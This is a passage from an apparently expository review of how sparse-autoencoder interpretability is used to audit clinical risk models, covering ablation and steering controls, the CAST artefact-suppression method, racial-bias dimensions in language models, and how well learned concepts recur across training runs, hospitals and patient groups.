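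The last experiment produced the largest change, but its method can push activations below zero instead of only setting them to zero. If the unaltered model's effect was close to the companion paper's 0.052, a change of −0.140 would make warfarin lower the INR. The random sets changed the effect by −0.055 on average, which would be enough to erase it, so an intervention this strong seems to disrupt the simulation whichever dimensions it targets.

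There were also too few random sets. With only ten, the INR dimensions would give the lowest of the 11 results one time in 11 even if they were no different from the others, so a change below the whole random range would still have missed the usual 5% level. Twenty sets would reduce that chance to one in 21, just under 5%, and a few hundred would make the test much more informative.

Subtracting only the dimensions' own part helped less here than one would expect from the 86-fold figure. At layer 6, the width of the random range fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Much of the remaining spread presumably comes from the random choice of dimensions for each set and the randomness of the generated records, which a cleaner intervention doesn't reduce.

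A significant result alone would not have shown that the dimensions carry the link between warfarin and INR, because suppressing dimensions for high INR results could make the model worse at generating those results for any reason. The researchers would have to check that, with the dimensions suppressed, the model still generates high INR results in other situations where it should, such as liver failure.

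### Steering and its spill-over

Steering works the other way around. The researcher adds a decoder direction to the hidden state and observes the output. Antal and colleagues did this with the dimensions for spring asthma, reflux with gastritis, and appendicitis in young people. For each one, they took 128 participants with the diagnosis, masked it, and added the direction at the masked position. The standard dose was the 75th percentile of the dimension's nonzero activations. They also tried 80 other doses, from −2 to 2 times the standard dose.

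Adding a direction raised the score for the matching diagnosis even in 128 matched participants who had no record of that diagnosis, at positions where the masked event was a different disease. This is expected if the asthma direction, for example, simply points towards the model's output for asthma. The result doesn't show that the model uses the dimension to predict who has asthma, or that spring has anything to do with the effect.

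Subtracting a direction lowered the score for its diagnosis, as it did for asthma, but ablating the dimension would have changed nothing at these positions because masking the diagnosis had already switched the dimension off. Subtraction pushed the hidden state beyond zero along that direction, which the dimension's own activations never do.

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that transplanting activations also has measurable effects on later parts of the model, for chosen source-target pairs. As with steering, this shows that a pathway exists, but an audit of a risk score has to trace that pathway to the score, in ordinary patients and with the dimension at its actual strength.

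### Effects in the model and effects in patients

Even a well-controlled ablation tests only the model. Suppose that removing FlatASCEND's sedation dimension lowered a predicted risk of death from 40% to 30%. That would show that the score depends on the dimension, but not that stopping the sedatives would save anyone, since doctors sedate patients who are already very ill.

Antal and colleagues likewise say that their coefficients are not causal changes in patient risk. They add that changing one dimension while holding the rest fixed may be impossible for any real record, because the encoder computes all the activations from the same hidden state. Editing the record, as in the tests with the 1 July dates, gives the model an input that could exist, but it often changes many dimensions at once.

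The discharge-note model gives a lower score to patients who walk independently. A nurse could lower a patient's score by adding "ambulatory" to the note, and a physiotherapist might lower it by helping the patient to walk again. Removing the dimension has the same effect on the score in both cases, although only the physiotherapist has helped the patient. The hospital would need a trial, or at least a careful comparison of similar patients, to find out whether walking practice prevents deaths.

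## Removing a suspect concept from the model

After showing that a risk score depends on a feature such as a note template, an auditor can remove that template's dimension to test whether the dependence does harm. If the template is a harmful shortcut, the model without it should perform as well or better on new patients, at least where the template is no longer associated with death.

If only the palliative ward at one hospital starts its notes with a row of dashes, the dashes predict death well there, and a model that can't use them will rank that hospital's patients less accurately. At a second hospital, where every ward uses dashes, the same model will probably be more accurate than the original. Lower accuracy at the first hospital therefore doesn't prove that removing the dimension was wrong, though higher accuracy there suggests that the dimension was mostly adding noise.

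*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses three kinds of test set: one where the shortcut appears equally often in every class, one without the shortcut, and one from outside data. Adding the shortcut to test images also lowered the performance of the clean baseline model, so an artefact may disturb a model that doesn't rely on it.

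### How CAST suppresses artefacts

Mu and Chen built removal into the training of their discharge-note models. CAST works in four steps:

1. A language model labels every dimension three times. A dimension goes on the suppression list only if all three runs call it a formatting or de-identification artefact and unrelated to death.
2. The software freezes the clinical model up to the layer where the SAE sits.
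3. At that layer, it subtracts only the listed dimensions' own parts from each token's hidden state.
4. It retrains the layers above, along with the final weighted sum, to predict death within 30 days from the altered states.

The subtraction stays in place when the model scores new patients. Ablation measures how much an existing score uses a dimension, whereas CAST measures how well a model performs after retraining without that dimension. During retraining, though, the upper layers may recover the same information from other dimensions.

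The list is deliberately short, with only 44% to 51% of the dimensions that were labelled an artefact in at least one run. Mu and Chen subtract every listed dimension, however little it affects the score, because a weak one could still shift predictions at a hospital with different templates. Their examples activate on line breaks, semicolons between list items, ticked boxes, and placeholders for names and dates.

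The rule seems to have missed at least one likely artefact, the section-heading dimension 1645. It also ignores artefacts of care, such as the hour of a blood test. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) considers a wider range of artefacts in a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest radiographs. Its AI agents separate real signs of collapse from likely shortcuts, such as medical devices and patient positioning, and score ordinary anatomy near the middle of the scale.

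The placeholder dimensions probably contribute little to the main results. The examples for these dimensions contain bracketed placeholders with asterisks, whereas MIMIC-IV notes use three underscores, according to the MIMIC documentation. Mu and Chen trained the SAEs on notes from both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, but the risk models only on MIMIC-IV.

### Results on discharge notes

The test set is 7,568 of the 49,832 MIMIC-IV notes, and about 270 of those 7,568 are from patients who died within 30 days. Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary retraining of the same layers and with deleting the identified artefacts from the text before training. ClinicalBERT processes 512 tokens at a time, and Clinical-Longformer processes 4,096. The entries are AUROCs.

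| Model and layer | Ordinary retraining | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST with TopK | CAST with Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

CAST beats ordinary retraining in five of the eight comparisons. In its best case, ClinicalBERT at layer 11, deleting the artefacts achieves almost the same gain, but deletion lowers the AUROC in the other three rows. Line breaks and headings may help a model detect where one part of a note ends, and CAST subtracts them only after the lower layers have processed them.

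At layer 4, CAST raised the AUROC of both models by 0.002 to 0.012 with both SAE types. Neither type was consistently best, so an auditor couldn't have known in advance which one to choose.

Mu and Chen used a paired bootstrap to check whether the differences could be due to which patients were in the test set. They drew test-set notes at random with replacement, so some notes appeared several times and others not at all. They scored both models on this sample, recorded the difference, and repeated the process 10,000 times. If CAST fails to beat ordinary retraining in 1% of the samples, the one-sided p-value is about 0.01. Using the same sample for both models matters because a sample with many difficult patients lowers both scores.

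The AUROC gain was significant at the 5% level in four of the eight comparisons, with a lowest p-value of 0.0002. No gain in the area under the precision–recall curve was significant. For Longformer at layer 11 with Matryoshka, the p-value for AUROC was 0.998, so CAST did worse in nearly every sample.

The bootstrap doesn't account for random variation between training runs, and Mu and Chen used a single random seed. At ClinicalBERT layer 11, the AUROC was 0.838, 0.843 or 0.858 depending on the type of SAE, although all three types suppress the same kinds of artefact. With a spread that large, I would want several seeds before attributing the best result to removing artefacts.

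Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual death rates, improved in seven of the eight comparisons. Mu and Chen measured it partly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). The largest proportional improvement, from 0.151 to 0.082 for Longformer, and the best score, 0.051 for ClinicalBERT, both came at layer 8 with Matryoshka. But predicting the average risk of 3.6% for every patient would score 0.036 × 0.964, or about 0.035, which is better than any of the models scored.

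The predicted risks are probably too high because training gives each death about 26 times the weight of a survival, to make up for the rarity of deaths. With a standard loss, this weighting would turn a true risk of 3.6% into a prediction of about 50%. Mu and Chen use a different loss, so the amount of inflation will differ. A hospital could correct much of it by using validation data to rescale the scores, without changing how patients are ranked. Both models need this correction before anyone can tell whether CAST improves calibration or just lowers the scores.

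The same problem inflates some gains in F1. For Longformer at layer 8 with Matryoshka, F1 rose from 0.203 to 0.323 when a predicted risk above 50% counted as a prediction of death. When each model used the threshold that worked best on validation data, F1 rose only from 0.279 to 0.307.

Mu and Chen also checked whether any subtraction of this size would help. At ClinicalBERT layer 11, they blocked equal numbers of artefact dimensions and mortality-related dimensions. Blocking the artefacts improved F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve, while blocking the mortality-related dimensions made both worse. This is decent evidence that the labels separate useful dimensions from less useful ones. However, the two sets were matched only in number, not in how often or how strongly the dimensions fire, and blocking clinical information is likely to hurt performance anyway. A fairer control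 would block random dimensions that are equally active and have neither label.

### Why MIMIC-III is not an external test

Mu and Chen also tested the trained models on 42,548 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, with similar results. ClinicalBERT at layer 11 with TopK rose from 0.826 to 0.842, while Longformer at layer 8 fell with every SAE type. Mu and Chen rightly describe MIMIC-III as a second evaluation set rather than a test of distribution shift, since both databases come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

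Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022), in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*, explain that MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV contain the same admissions from 2008 to 2012 under different patient numbers. Mu and Chen don't mention removing this overlap, so some of the MIMIC-III test notes may describe admissions that the models trained on. The CareVue subset would avoid this problem because it keeps only MIMIC-III patients who are not in MIMIC-IV. But the subset is biased, because removing people who came back in later years leaves too many who died.

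The SAEs were also trained on 120,000 MIMIC-III notes. Notes from a hospital with different templates and a different way of hiding names would be a much better test of whether CAST removes shortcuts.

### Race in clinical language models

A template has no medical meaning, so suppressing it risks little. Race is harder because it can affect a prediction through prejudice in the records, differences in care and real differences in disease rates. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) is the most direct study of SAEs on this problem. It used existing SAEs for two general-purpose language models, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

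They ran MIMIC-III discharge summaries of Black and white patients through each model, took each dimension's maximum activation over the tokens, and trained a logistic regression to predict race from these values. The dimension with the largest coefficient had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger, although only 4.3% of the notes mention race. It fires on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

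Ahsan and Wallace then added this dimension's direction to the hidden states while the model read 500 short hospital histories and answered whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Dimensions for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason.

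This result is disturbing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of race, because the dimension also fires on fights with the police and adding it may have introduced violence directly. In addition, the dimensions for white patients came from later layers, because Ahsan and Wallace found none in the middle layers that fired only on race.

The first removal test used a simple task in which the model had to invent a patient with a given condition. The table shows the share of 500 such patients who were Black. The instruction was to avoid demographics based only on stereotypes.

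| Condition | No change | With an instruction | Dimension set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Zeroing the dimension had the larger effect. But Ahsan and Wallace replaced the hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions and don't report a control run that used the reconstructions with nothing removed, so reconstruction error may explain part of the drop. A lower share is not always better, since fibroids are more common in Black women and Ahsan and Wallace set no target share.

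The more realistic tasks used patient histories or pain-treatment cases that were identical except for the patient's stated race and, in the pain cases, a name chosen to match. Ahsan and Wallace measured how far the model's score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no". This margin differed significantly between the Black and white versions in all five combinations of task and model. The difference was largest for uterine fibroids, at 0.51, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 1.7. In the smaller model, the difference for pain treatment favoured Black patients.

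Zeroing all the race-related dimensions, seven in one model and nine in the other, hardly helped. The gap fell by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and didn't change in the other three cases. Zeroing race-related dimensions in five layers at once changed the answers no more than zeroing them in one. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases and overcorrected in the fifth, cocaine abuse.

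The study tested two sizes of one model family, used mostly notes from the Boston hospital, and included only Black and white patients. The models answered questions without being trained on the outcome, as a risk model would be. Retraining the upper layers, as CAST does, might change the result in either direction.

### What suppression leaves behind and what it takes away

The effect may be weak partly because race is spread over much of the hidden state. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma et al., 2025) found that language models encode gender in a few middle layers, where it is easy to alter, but that race is somewhat more distributed. If race is spread out in the hidden state, zeroing the dimensions with racial labels leaves the racial information in other dimensions intact.

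A patient's record contains information about race in many forms. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives this as the reason that deleting a protected attribute from a model's inputs doesn't make the model fair. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested how well a classifier could tell Black from white patients using nursing notes from two hospitals. After they deleted every explicit mention of race, the classifier still had an AUROC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race at the first hospital lowered its AUROC only to 0.73.

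Some of those words were medical, such as "sickle" and "asthma". Others probably reflect differences in care. Nurses recorded bruising and redness more often for white patients, perhaps because they missed these signs on darker skin. Forty-two physicians who read the redacted notes guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. Clinicians who review a list of dimensions are therefore unlikely to recognise all the proxies for race.

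Adam and colleagues also simulated a treatment that equally ill Black patients received less often. A model trained on the redacted notes still learned the bias. When the treatment gap in the training data was 30 percentage points, the gap in the model's recommendations was nearly 10. If a model is retrained on such data after a race dimension is suppressed, its upper layers can likewise reduce the training loss by using proxies for race. An auditor can check for proxies by training a new classifier to predict race from the altered hidden states.

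Removing more information can make some errors unavoidable. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, consider hidden states with the same distribution in every group. A model that uses only these states must flag the same share of each group. If 12% of one group and 5% of another have the disease, the model's error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 7 percentage points.

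Parikh and colleagues tested removing information about sex on chest X-rays, after deleting half of the women with the disease from the data to make the disease rarer in women. For fluid in the lungs, the removal cut the AUROC for predicting sex from 0.98 to 0.62, but the AUROC for predicting the disease fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. The difference between the sexes in error rates shrank from 0.10 to 0.05, while the difference in calibration (how far the average predicted risk was from the actual rate) grew from 0.01 to 0.10. They recommend keeping the minimum demographic information needed for accurate prediction rather than removing all of it.

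Something similar happens when race is removed from an ordinary risk model. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without race for 4,230 patients. At a 5% risk threshold, the model without race missed 12.0% of recurrences in Hispanic patients, compared with 9.2% for the model with race, although the intervals overlap. The model without race also underestimated risk for high-risk Black patients. Yet its overall benefit for Black and white patients was slightly higher, so the study doesn't settle whether removing race is harmful for every group.

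Removing a spurious feature can also make a model more sensitive to other spurious features. Khani and Liang (2020) proved this for a class of linear models in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. They also proved that removal can lower accuracy, even when the feature is equally common in every class. After suppressing a dimension, the auditor should therefore trace the new score from the beginning.

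### Choosing a remedy

Fixing the data is the best choice when the records or the outcome are wrong. If UK Biobank gave unknown dates a separate marker instead of 1 July, no dimension for false dates would need removing. Adam and colleagues cite a referral algorithm whose outcome was wrong. It predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for health and so referred too few Black patients. Suppressing a dimension wouldn't help there, because the model would still be trained to predict costs. However, fixing data takes time, and some missing facts can't be recovered.

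If the data are correct but the model shouldn't have them, changing the inputs is simpler than suppressing the concept. The clearest case is discharge codes in a first-day alarm. Anyone can check that the codes are absent, whereas checking a suppressed dimension requires access to the hidden states. Even for templates, deletion takes so little effort that an auditor should try it before suppression. For a general-purpose language model, a one-sentence instruction is an equally easy first attempt.

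Suppression makes most sense when a pattern appears in a few dimensions but has no separate place in the input, as with a department's writing style. It may also suit a hospital that can access the hidden states of a model it bought but can't repair the training data. The evidence for suppression is still limited, since CAST's gains come from one outcome at one hospital and deletion matched the largest gain. A hospital that tries suppression should keep the original model for comparison.

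Retiring the model is right when removing the concept leaves little useful accuracy. If a mortality model's AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.72 without the discharge codes, and the hospital already has a severity score that reaches 0.75, there is no reason to repair the model. A hospital may also switch off an alert temporarily if it is harming patients and a repair will take months. That decision depends on what staff would use instead, because their unaided judgement may have the same biases that the model learned from their records.

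## Whether concepts recur across retraining, hospitals and patient groups

If an auditor retrains the SAE on the same frozen model and the same patients, some of the dimensions already named and traced to the risk score will probably be missing from the new dictionary. Because the clinical model hasn't changed, a concept that appears in only one dictionary may reflect that training run more than the model. Moving the audit to another hospital, or to patients who were rare in the training data, raises similar doubts.

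### Why two dictionaries of one model differ

An SAE starts from random weights and trains on the records in random order. Many dictionaries have nearly the same loss, so the starting weights and record order determine which one training reaches. In the cardiorenal example, one run may learn a single concept for combined heart and kidney failure, and the next may learn a separate concept for each.

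The encoder adds to the problem because it computes all the activations in one fast pass, which only approximates the best activations for the current dictionary. Training then adjusts the decoder directions to fit these imperfect activations. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured the effect on artificial data with known directions and activations. With 3,072 true directions, an SAE with a plain sparsity penalty learned the directions almost perfectly (average cosine 0.983), but its activations had an average correlation of only 0.833 with the true ones. Optimising the activations separately for each input, with the same dictionary, raised the correlation to 0.975.

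With 12,288 true directions, a TopK SAE failed almost completely. Its average cosine was 0.181, and better activations couldn't make up for such a poor dictionary. Recovery also got worse when some directions occurred much more often than others. Health records have this imbalance, since high blood pressure is common and most diseases are rare.

### How to match dimensions across runs

The numbering of dimensions is arbitrary, so dimension 60 in one run has no connection with dimension 60 in the next. The usual way to pair them is by the cosine of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose two runs have two dimensions each, with these cosines:

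| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Taking the highest-scoring pair first links A1 to B1 and leaves A2 with B2, a pair that scores only 0.30. A one-to-one assignment instead chooses the pairs with the highest total score, here A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. With a cut-off of 0.7, the assignment finds two matches and the simpler method finds one. The assignment also ensures that no two dimensions share a partner.

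Two random directions in a space of 384 coordinates almost never have a cosine above 0.3, so 0.7 is far above what chance would produce. Clinically, though, 0.7 is a loose standard. The cardiorenal direction (0.6, 0.8) and the heart failure direction (0, 1) have a cosine of 0.8, so they would count as the same dimension, even though one added 0.2 to the risk score in the earlier example and the other subtracted 0.4.

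Checking whether matched dimensions fire on the same tokens is a useful second test. If a dimension fires on 400 tokens in one run and its match in another run fires on 500, with 300 in common, their F1 is 2 × 300/(400 + 500), or 0.67. This test would separate the cardiorenal pattern from heart failure if enough patients had heart failure alone.

### Three sets of retraining results

The three clinical studies that retrained their SAEs used very different criteria.

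| Audited model | What the study compared | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlatASCEND, layer 0 | Decoder directions | Cosine above 0.7 across three runs | 42.3% of dimensions |
| FlatASCEND, layer 6 | Decoder directions | Cosine above 0.7 across three runs | 21.0% of dimensions |
| UK Biobank model | A mixture of similarity measures | Score of at least 0.70 in two of three runs | 53.0% of dimensions with enough activations |
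| UK Biobank model | The same mixture | Matches spanning all three runs | 36.8% of the same dimensions |
| Intensive-care transformer | Weights on clinical variables | No cut-off; average over matched pairs from three runs | Mean cosine 0.724 |

For FlatASCEND, Sainsbury and colleagues matched dimensions by one-to-one assignment on the INSPECT data. The share of dimensions with a match fell from 42.3% at the input to 24.1% at layer 3 and 19.8% at layer 9, which they attribute to deeper dimensions being less tied to single tokens. Most dimensions had no match even at the input. The TopK rule makes 16 dimensions fire on every token, and many sets of 16 vectors add up to the same hidden state.

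The paper gives no figure for how well concepts recur across retraining on MIMIC-IV, the dataset that supplied the troponin and sedation dimensions. It describes its broader results, such as how well the activations predict death, as appearing stable in the runs examined, but doesn't measure this formally.

Antal and colleagues scored each pair of UK Biobank dimensions with a weighted sum. The weights are 0.30 for similarity of the decoder directions, 0.25 for overlap of firing, 0.20 for similarity of the main diagnoses, and 0.25 for clinical context, demographic and calendar patterns, effects on the model's output, and the automatically found rules combined. A pair that scores 0.5 for decoder directions and 0.8 for everything else counts as a match, with a total of 0.71, but a pair with identical directions and 0.5 for everything else totals 0.65 and does not.

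They then joined matches into groups. If a dimension in the first run matches one in the second, and that one matches a third dimension, all three go in the same group even if the first and third don't match directly. This makes it easier for a dimension to count as recurring than if every pair had to match.

The percentages also depend on whether they count dimensions or distinct patterns. If three runs have ten dimensions each, and four of the ten recur in every run while the other six are unique to their run, then 12 of the 30 dimensions (40%) recur everywhere. But the runs contain 22 distinct patterns (the four shared ones and 18 others), and only four of these (18%) recur everywhere. Similarly, in the UK Biobank results, 36.8% of dimensions recur in all three runs, but only 17.7% of groups do. The percentage of dimensions is the right one for an auditor who has a single dictionary and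 wants to know the chance that a given dimension recurs.

How often a dimension recurs across training runs varies a lot by type. Of the dimensions that detect a single event, usually a diagnosis, 77.2% recurred in at least one other run and 67.0% in all three. Dimensions defined only by the patient's other diagnoses recurred in at least one other run 58.3% of the time, and most other context-dependent types recurred less consistently. The easiest dimensions to reproduce are therefore mostly those that repeat an input token. Dimensions that appeared in only one run also tended to have fewer activations, so concepts for rare diseases may be harder to reproduce.

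All five dimensions that Antal and colleagues chose as illustrations, including the one for 1 July, had counterparts in all three runs. Of the ten inputs they showed for the depression classifier, seven recurred in at least one other run, but the one for diagnoses recorded in primary care didn't.

Yeo and colleagues report a "decoder cosine" that compares the weights each dimension gives to clinical variables such as lactate or blood pressure, not directions in the hidden state. Each dimension reconstructs at most three variables, and two dimensions that share two of three equally weighted variables have a cosine of 0.67. The reported average of 0.724 is only slightly higher. Across patients, the activations of matched dimensions had a correlation of 0.408, compared with 0.093 for random pairs. A dimension's activation in one run therefore explains only about 17% of the variation in its partner's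 activation.

The 0.724 is even less impressive when compared with the matches between different clinical models. Yeo and colleagues matched the transformer's dictionary with those of four other models and got cosines between 0.712 and 0.801, about the same as for retraining the SAE on one model. The activation correlations were much lower, between 0.108 and 0.246. They conclude that the variable groupings come largely from the data. Their SAE is also trained to favour dimensions that stay within one organ system, which pushes every dictionary towards similar groupings. A grouping that appears in all five models is therefore weak evidence about what any one of them has learned.

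The choice of important concepts varies less between training runs if the dictionary stays fixed. When Yeo and colleagues retrained only the network that picks 64 concepts per patient, two runs shared roughly 53 of them. An auditor who reports only this kind of stability leaves out the larger variation that comes from retraining the dictionary.

The three studies cannot be ranked from these figures, because a share above a cut-off and an average over all pairs measure different things. The studies also differ in what they compare and which dimensions they exclude. The mean cosine of 0.79 for matched dimensions at FlatASCEND's layer 6 is higher than 0.724, but it covers only the 21% that had already passed the cut-off. If none of the rarely active UK Biobank dimensions recurred, including them would lower the 36.8% to about 28%. A fair comparison would have to apply the same criterion to all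 three sets of dictionaries.

SAEs on large language models are also unstable. Sainsbury and colleagues compare their 21% with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported for those SAEs in 2025, and suggest that FlatASCEND's smaller size and vocabulary explain the difference. Short training could be another reason.

### Making the dictionary more consistent

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues published a remedy, ConSDL, which drops the encoder. It searches for the best activations for each hidden state, then re-estimates the nonzero ones without the sparsity penalty, which removes the shrinkage that penalty causes. It updates the dictionary only after this re-estimation. An extra loss term discourages dimensions that activate together from having similar directions.

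In all 16 artificial settings, ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly. On vision and language models, it improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for activations, relative to the average of six kinds of SAE. The tests didn't include a clinical prediction model, but the method needs only hidden states, so an auditor could try it on one. The search takes more computation than a single encoder pass.

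In the artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more between runs were also closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. This is a good reason to prefer consistent methods, but agreement doesn't prove that a dimension is meaningful. For example, principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, but those directions are often impossible to interpret clinically.

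### Disease associations at new hospitals

The largest test at new hospitals used Glyph, a November 2026 system from Holland and colleagues for CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory histories. They trained the SAEs at Stanford's main hospital and applied them unchanged elsewhere. The 4,463 associations with later disease came from 397 of the 4,285 SAE dimensions. An association counted as replicated if it was still positive and significant in the new cohort. The last column gives the replication rate for a parallel analysis that used patients' existing phecodes instead of SAE dimensions.

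| Cohort | Patients | Associations tested | Replicated | Replicated with phecodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patients, Stanford's main hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 69.3% | 49.1% |
| Community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 74.3% | 63.9% |
| Mayo Clinic, four hospitals | 6,085 | 3,109 | 54.7% | – |

Only the last two cohorts come from new hospitals. Holland and colleagues left out the laboratory dimensions at the Mayo Clinic because fewer than a third of the scans there had laboratory results. The 54.7% therefore covers a different set of associations from the other two figures, and readers can't tell from the totals whether that set is easier or harder.

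Some associations replicated across cohorts. The dimension for cirrhosis with swollen veins predicted later liver cancer in all four, with odds ratios of 2.45, 2.55, 1.73 and 1.64 per standard deviation of activation. By contrast, a dimension for metastatic cancer had 32 associations at Stanford, of which 26 replicated at the community hospital and none at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues suspect that different coding practices explain the discrepancy. If they are right, the dimension could still work well at the Mayo Clinic, and the associations failed to replicate because the codes used to test it differ there.

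How well SAEs transfer between hospitals also depends on the type of input. When Holland and colleagues moved the frozen SAEs from site to site, reconstruction stayed good for scans and laboratory histories but declined steadily for radiology reports. Radiologists at different hospitals write differently, so an auditor of a model that reads notes should repeat the reconstruction test at each new hospital before interpreting any dimension there.

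A larger share of associations replicated for the SAE dimensions than for the phecodes, but the phecodes produced more significant associations overall. The comparison also isn't entirely even, because the 141 diseases were ones the underlying models predicted well. In a narrower comparison of ten selected dimensions per disease with the corresponding phecodes, the replication rates were 64.8% for the dimensions and 54.8% for the phecodes, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

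Replication also doesn't show what a dimension represents. The imaging dimension I87 had 96 associations, more than any other, and 73 of them replicated at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues still call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", because neither gallbladder removal nor liver disease fully accounts for it. Many associations may also reflect general illness. Only 26.8% of the original 4,463 associations remained significant at Stanford after adjustment for age, sex, other measured characteristics and up to ten other dimensions.

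Most importantly for an audit, Glyph tests whether the dimensions are associated with later disease, not whether a deployed model relies on them. Even if a hospital's mortality model didn't use cirrhosis at all, the cirrhosis dimension would still predict liver cancer at every site. Glyph also uses the same frozen dictionary everywhere, so its replication rates don't show whether training a second SAE would produce the same 397 dimensions.

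### Moving a risk model between databases

Yeo and colleagues trained a complete risk model and its dictionary on MIMIC-III, then applied both unchanged to MIMIC-IV. They used only MIMIC-IV admissions from 2014 onwards to avoid counting the same patients twice. The model's AUROC for death in hospital barely changed, from 0.861 to 0.864.

They then replaced the measurements that the dictionary ranked as most important. This changed the predicted risk by an average of 0.149 on MIMIC-III and 0.130 on MIMIC-IV. With rankings from integrated gradients, the average change fell from 0.086 to 0.045, while with rankings from the model's own attention weights it hardly moved (0.100 to 0.097). So the measurements the dictionary ranked highest still influenced predictions in the newer MIMIC-IV records, more than those ranked highest by the other two methods.

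Of the 1,280 dimensions, 440 were never selected for any MIMIC-IV patient, compared with 26 for MIMIC-III. Yeo and colleagues take this to mean that some MIMIC-III patterns don't occur in the newer population. Three of the 135 variables had no measurements in MIMIC-IV, but if variables were spread evenly over the dictionary, those three would account for only about 85 dimensions. An auditor would want to know what the other unused dimensions had in common, because any that depended on the older record system, for example, would be strong candidates for recording artefacts.

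Both databases come from the same Boston hospital, so this tests whether concepts recur over time, not across hospitals. For FlatASCEND, Sainsbury and colleagues fitted a new SAE on eICU, which covers 208 hospitals, but they didn't match its dimensions to those of the old SAE, so it is unknown whether the concepts recurred.

### Patient groups

A dimension can also mean different things for different groups of patients at one hospital. This is a separate problem from suppressing a race-related dimension, because it can affect a dimension unrelated to race, such as one for kidney disease.

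The only relevant figures for FlatASCEND come from 5,000 eICU patients. Sainsbury and colleagues used the SAE activations from the first 48 hours to predict death and calculated the AUROC by race and ethnicity.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,811 | 206 | 0.864 |
| Black | 568 | 28 | 0.911 |
| Hispanic | 210 | 10 | 0.878 |
| Other or unknown | 354 | 19 | 0.878 |

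There are too few deaths to conclude that the activations work better for Black patients. With 28 deaths in that group, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 0.98. With ten deaths among Hispanic patients, the interval is about 0.74 to 1. Sainsbury and colleagues say that the numbers are too small for strong conclusions about equity, and they didn't check calibration in each group. The table also measures how well thousands of activations predict death together, so it wouldn't show whether some dimensions had different clinical meanings in different groups if their combined prediction held up.

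Testing what a dimension means requires a separate comparison with codes in each group. Suppose a dimension fires on 80 of every 100 patients with kidney disease and on 20 of every 900 without it. The table shows the results for four imaginary groups of 1,000 patients.

| Group | Patients with the N18 code | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case has the code | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half the cases have no code | 50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
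| The disease is rarer | 25 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| The dimension misses half of the cases it would usually detect | 100 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The dimension behaves the same way in the first three groups, and only the coding or the number of cases differs. The dimension itself fails only in the last group. This could happen if it responds to visits to kidney specialists as well as to creatinine, and half of the patients in that group have never seen a specialist.

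When a dimension has low precision but normal recall in a patient group, the likely cause is the diagnosis codes or the frequency of the disease. Low recall is more likely a problem with the dimension itself. This test can mislead, because doctors may code only the sickest patients in some groups. A chart review would resolve most cases.

Overall recall can easily hide the failure. If the last group makes up 5% of the hospital's patients and everyone else resembles the first group, overall recall is 0.78 instead of 0.80. Estimating recall in a small group may also take more data than auditors expect. If a dimension fires on eight of ten patients with a code, its true recall could be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.97. Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points takes about 250 patients with the code.

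### What to report

A statement that a dictionary is "stable" is useless without the details behind it. An audit should give:

1. The number of SAE runs, and whether they differed only in the random seed or also in the training patients or the clinical model.
2. The matching criterion, including the cut-off, the treatment of several matches to one dimension, and any dimensions left out of the denominator.
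3. For every named concept, the number of runs in which it recurred and the range of its contribution to the risk score.
4. For each new hospital and patient group, the number of patients with the relevant code or outcome, with an interval for each result.

It is practical to train SAEs of this size five times, and a concept found in only one run shouldn't appear in the main findings without a warning. An auditor might write, "Sedation recurred in four of five runs, at a cosine above 0.7 and a firing overlap above 0.6, and added between 0.15 and 0.22 to the score." If the range had included zero, the auditor could report that the pattern recurs but not that the score depends on it.

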